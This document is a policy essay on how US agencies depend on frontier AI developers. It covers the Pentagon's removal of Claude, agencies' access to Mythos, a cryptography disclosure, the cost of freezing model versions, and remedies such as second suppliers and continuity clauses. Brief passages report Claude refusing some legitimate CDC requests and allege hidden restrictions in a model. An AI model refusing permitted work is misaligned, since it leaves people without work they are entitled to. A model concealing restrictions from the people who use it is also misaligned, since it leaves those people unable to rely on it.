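Unlike Japan and Australia, the US government can give orders to American developers, but it does not build frontier models itself. Its agencies rent them from a few companies. By 2026 some agencies were using them to sort intelligence reports and look for security flaws in classified networks. A developer can fail such an agency in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

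### How a developer can let an agency down

A developer can rule out a use in its contract, as Anthropic did with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The agency knows the limit in advance and can look for another supplier. OpenAI's replacement deal came within hours, Fortune (2026) reported, but moving the work took about seven months. There is no public evidence that a developer has halted an American military operation by refusing a request.

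A model's skills, errors and refusals can all shift when a developer trains a new version, even if nobody intends harm. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Claude might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", Bloomberg reported. Anthropic denied this, and the public record contains no example of a hidden restriction. An agency that has kept the old version can go back to it within days, once somebody notices a problem with the new one. If the developer hosts the model and has retired the old version, the agency has to wait for a correction.

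Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while OpenAI's agents were attacking the company. The CDC could wait while Anthropic fixed the problem, but during an attack the only quick solution is to switch to another model that is already installed.

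A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it within hours. The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Anthropic answered that it cannot control its models once they are on classified systems. In the one documented case of an American security agency suddenly losing a model, the government's own export order cut off the NSA's access to Mythos 5 in June.

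Thieves could use a stolen account to run a restricted model or read what an agency has asked it. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. A developer can close a stolen account in minutes, but if thieves copied the model's weights, neither the developer nor the government could get them back.

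A developer could also run out of money. None of the leading American developers has failed, so nobody knows what would happen to their government customers. A court would probably let a bankrupt developer keep its computers running for a while, because its customers are one of its most valuable assets. But the company could ask to drop contracts that lose money, such as the $1 deals of 2025. American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer with a software licence go on using that software, but it does not make the bankrupt company supply updates. This protects an agency much less if it only rents access to a hosted model.

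Finally, a developer may discover a danger before the state does, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December.

### Removing Claude while asking for Mythos

In the spring of 2026 the Department of War was removing Anthropic's models while other agencies were trying to get them.

Claude was the first AI model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System, a data platform it runs for the military. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports. The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the president's order (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). The order permitted this during a six-month phase-out.

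A March memo told officials to clear systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence first but allowed for exemptions after the six months, Firstpost reported. One adviser to military organisations estimated that certifying replacements could take 12 to 18 months, according to Fine Day Radio. An official said staff had meanwhile gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Programmers missed Anthropic's coding tool, but a senior official said they should not depend on a single tool.

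The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September. Breaking Defense then obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that set a new 180-day limit. If the 180 days ran from that date, the deadline was 29 September. By 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth announced the designation, the department had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The department did better than its users had feared, helped by what *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls a "fast-tracked migration". But 220 days would be far too long for a commander who lost a model during a campaign.

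Civilian agencies had different worries. The Department of Energy is responsible for protecting the power grid, and the Treasury the financial system. Mythos could help both find vulnerabilities in companies and local governments. An official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic.

Even that exception was incomplete, because the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. In April, a source told Axios that use of the model was spreading elsewhere in the Department of War. The department's lawyers were arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Axios reported that by the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation.

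Many agencies were still waiting to use the model, and Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) describes technology chiefs who blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director. Some could not get the model, while others did not know how they were supposed to use it. One person spoke of a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic. Without guidance from the White House, officials responsible for government networks learned about a new danger in an early May briefing from Anthropic, the company selling the defence against it.

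The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June. The White House had not yet set clear rules for using it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. By July, CISA was using the model to scan government code for flaws, according to unnamed sources cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*.

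Two days after CISA got access, the Commerce Department issued its export order and Anthropic shut down Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose the model. The agency's red teams, which attack its systems to test them, reportedly lost access too, because their permission came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A US official said Senator Mark Warner had misunderstood an account of one of these controlled red-team tests when he claimed that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

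The NSA employs only US citizens, so an order about foreign nationals did not need to affect it. A sentence in Lutnick's letter exempting federal agencies, along with separate access for them, could probably have let NSA analysts keep using the model. Anthropic was able to restore Mythos 5 to some federal agencies from 26 June, though it is unclear whether these included the red teams. The NSA may also have kept earlier versions under older arrangements.

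In both cases, an American agency lost access to a model because another part of the government had acted against the developer. No contract with Anthropic could have prevented this, but officials could have by checking which agencies used a model before restricting it. One person told Defense One that even with access, agencies have to confirm the flaws a model reports and decide what to do about them.

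### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, and a weakness in the mathematics gives an attacker a shortcut to solving them.

In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that they "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the companies knew before officials did. The June executive order would not necessarily have helped, because its review covers at most the 30 days before trusted partners get a model, and developers can test a model internally for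 months before that.

The companies apparently had no legal duty to report a mathematical discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" and cited a White House accord. The accord, which six AI companies signed in September, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

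The public received this information in a confusing order. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, a new kind designed to resist future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On 2 December, the NSA urged faster adoption of post-quantum encryption, citing what AI companies had privately told it. Eight technology companies backed the call. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

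The published attack concerns the new standards, including an algorithm called ML-KEM, while the secret weaknesses affect older cryptography in use today. The companies say the two findings are unrelated, but many people confused them. Nobody has disclosed whether the secret findings weaken assumptions behind the older systems or break those systems completely. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the online speculation that resulted. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and one US official told Axios that people did not have to hoard food.

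A weak encryption method is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw, which usually needs one patch from one maintainer. The method has to be replaced in every browser, bank and satellite that relies on it, and both ends of a connection must support the replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch their own systems but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most government bodies have older equipment and fewer engineers than either company. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the most sensitive US networks already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's existing rules. Even after a network has switched, a foreign intelligence service could read messages it recorded earlier if it learns to break the old encryption.

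Two laboratories found such weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others could too, though the inference is weaker for laboratories without comparable models. Some people had wanted to bar American AI companies from cryptographic research. The companies replied that laboratories in other countries would continue such research, and that early discoveries give defenders time to act. This argument is persuasive as long as whoever finds a weakness tells the defenders. The two companies did so, and they also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But both companies now hold the findings, as does the government, so a breach at either company could give them to an attacker.

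A law could require developers to report a serious weakness in widely used infrastructure within, say, 72 hours. The report should probably go to CISA as well as the NSA, because the NSA also breaks foreign codes and might prefer to keep a useful weakness secret. The agencies would need mathematicians to check the claim. This would cost far less than a state laboratory that tried to make every discovery first.

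### The cost of freezing a model

An agency that fears an unwelcome update can keep using the version it has tested, but that version will become outdated. The D.C. Circuit saw this problem with relying on an old version of Claude.

METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The Pentagon first allowed 180 days for removing Claude. At that rate, task length would double about 1.6 times in that period, so the newest models would handle tasks about three times as long as the frozen model could.

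| Frozen for | Doublings | How many times longer the newest models' tasks are |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 180 days | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 |
| 18 months | 5.0 | 32 |

If the frozen model could complete 24-hour tasks, the newest models would manage about 75-hour tasks after 180 days, assuming progress continues at the recent pace.

The frozen model has not necessarily lost two-thirds of its military value. METR mostly tests software tasks, and the frozen model may already summarise intelligence reports well enough. A newer model's ability to complete longer tasks half the time may be of no use in a weapon system, because no commander would accept that failure rate. A new version also makes errors that operators have not yet learned to expect, so the older model may be preferable for a system that warns of missile attacks, even if it can do less.

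The calculation is more relevant to contests in which the opponent also improves. If an agency freezes the model that searches its network for flaws, attackers with newer models may find flaws that the frozen model misses. An agency could therefore freeze the model in its warning system while updating its cyber tools quickly. If it tested each update for thirty days, the newest models could handle tasks about 1.2 times as long as its cyber tools could, a modest disadvantage to accept for catching a bad update.

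### What developers need from the government

Developers also depend on the government. They need security clearances to work on classified systems, and since June 2026 they have in practice needed officials' agreement to release some models.

In April, before the export order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the Mythos programme, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). One reported concern was that Anthropic lacked the computing power for so many users. Anthropic denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying compute was "not a constraint". If officials were right, agencies would have been competing with private companies for the same machines.

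Military contracts matter less to a developer with many other customers. Anthropic told Fortune that more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the week after the Pentagon's decision. A company that sold only to the military could hardly have refused it. But Anthropic could not have survived for long if the June order had kept its best models from everyone.

Competition between developers protects the government from a refusal because it can turn to another developer. It also lets the government pressure developers one at a time, which makes it harder for any one of them to keep limits on how the government uses its models. Developers could match that power only by refusing together.

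### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Helps with | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Certifying and maintaining each model | Refusal, blocked work, withdrawal, bankruptcy | Uses that every supplier refuses |
| Weights on government hardware | Chips, secure buildings and specialist staff | Withdrawal, unwanted updates, bankruptcy | Access to newer versions; theft from the government |
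| Fixed versions with notice of changes | Falling behind newer models | Changed behaviour | Refusal and withdrawal |
| Continuity clauses | Probably a higher price | Withdrawal and bankruptcy, for a limited time | Orders from the government itself |
| Open-weight models | Weaker performance; the agency must add its own safeguards | Refusal, withdrawal, bankruptcy | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
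| State-built models | Billions of dollars and years of work | Most failures by a supplier | Discoveries at more advanced private laboratories |
| Compulsion or public ownership | Lawsuits, compensation, loss of staff | Refusal and withdrawal | Breaches, and abuse by the state |

For most work, a second supplier offers the best value, but only if its model is already running. Even with a signed contract, the Pentagon spent seven months moving its work. An agency could send a tenth of its ordinary requests to the second model, so that staff know its weaknesses and the software already works with it. The two models should also run on different clouds, or one fault could stop both. After the dispute with Anthropic, the department expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. That protects it against losing any one of them, but OpenAI's contract also limits domestic surveillance, so a second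 supplier may refuse some of the same uses as the first.

Otto similarly argues that an organisation is safer if it can change encryption algorithms quickly than if it trusts one completely.

Holding the weights gives an agency more security than using a hosted service, which matters most for functions that must work in wartime. The department already had part of this protection on classified networks, because Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it. Full custody would also let the agency retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Developers have good reason to resist this, because each additional copy increases the risk of theft and they cannot enforce their limits if they cannot see how an agency uses a model.

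Agencies could add inexpensive continuity clauses to their next contracts. A developer might promise to keep serving the agency, at the same price and with the same version, for eight months after either side ends the agreement, which is roughly how long it took to replace Claude. A neutral company could also hold a copy of the weights and release it to the agency if the developer went bankrupt. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier, so at least one developer might accept a continuity clause. However, a court could take months to enforce the clause against a developer that stopped serving the agency.

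A state laboratory could train models without any company's permission and would employ people able to recognise a discovery like the one in cryptography. It would have to compete with private developers for chips and researchers. If it were a year behind them, its models would complete tasks about a tenth as long on METR's measure, or a sixth as long at the slower rate of progress that AISI estimated in February for cyber tasks. Such models might be good enough to sort reports, but an agency defending its networks would still want a private developer's model. Paying government scientists to work inside private laboratories would give officials some of the same knowledge much sooner.

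### Compulsion, ownership and abuse

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. If a developer already sells a suitable model, the government could use the act to keep the service running during a war. Hegseth's threat in February went further because he wanted a version of Claude without restrictions, which Anthropic did not offer. A court might well decide that the act lets the government have its orders filled first but not demand a different product. Even if the government won, it would depend on the skill and goodwill of engineers who could resign.

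Public ownership would need an act of Congress. President Truman tried to take over the country's steel mills without one in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Constitution would also require fair compensation, probably hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading developer. The government would then own the developer's current models, but if the best researchers left, it might fall behind the companies they joined.

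The more serious problem is that officials could misuse a model that nobody outside the government controls. If hundreds of analysts had to profile a million people by hand, any of them might object, resign or tell a journalist. If a model does the work, a handful of officials could run the programme. The developer may then be one of the few outsiders left who can refuse, and state ownership would remove that check.

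A developer's refusal to allow mass surveillance is a poor substitute for law, since the developer could later change its mind and sell the capability. But a limit built into the software applies from the first request, even in a secret programme. If the government takes custody of a model's weights, Congress could replace some of that lost protection by requiring usage records that the agency cannot alter and giving them to inspectors outside its chain of command. Congress would have to do so before the transfer, while the developer can still refuse.
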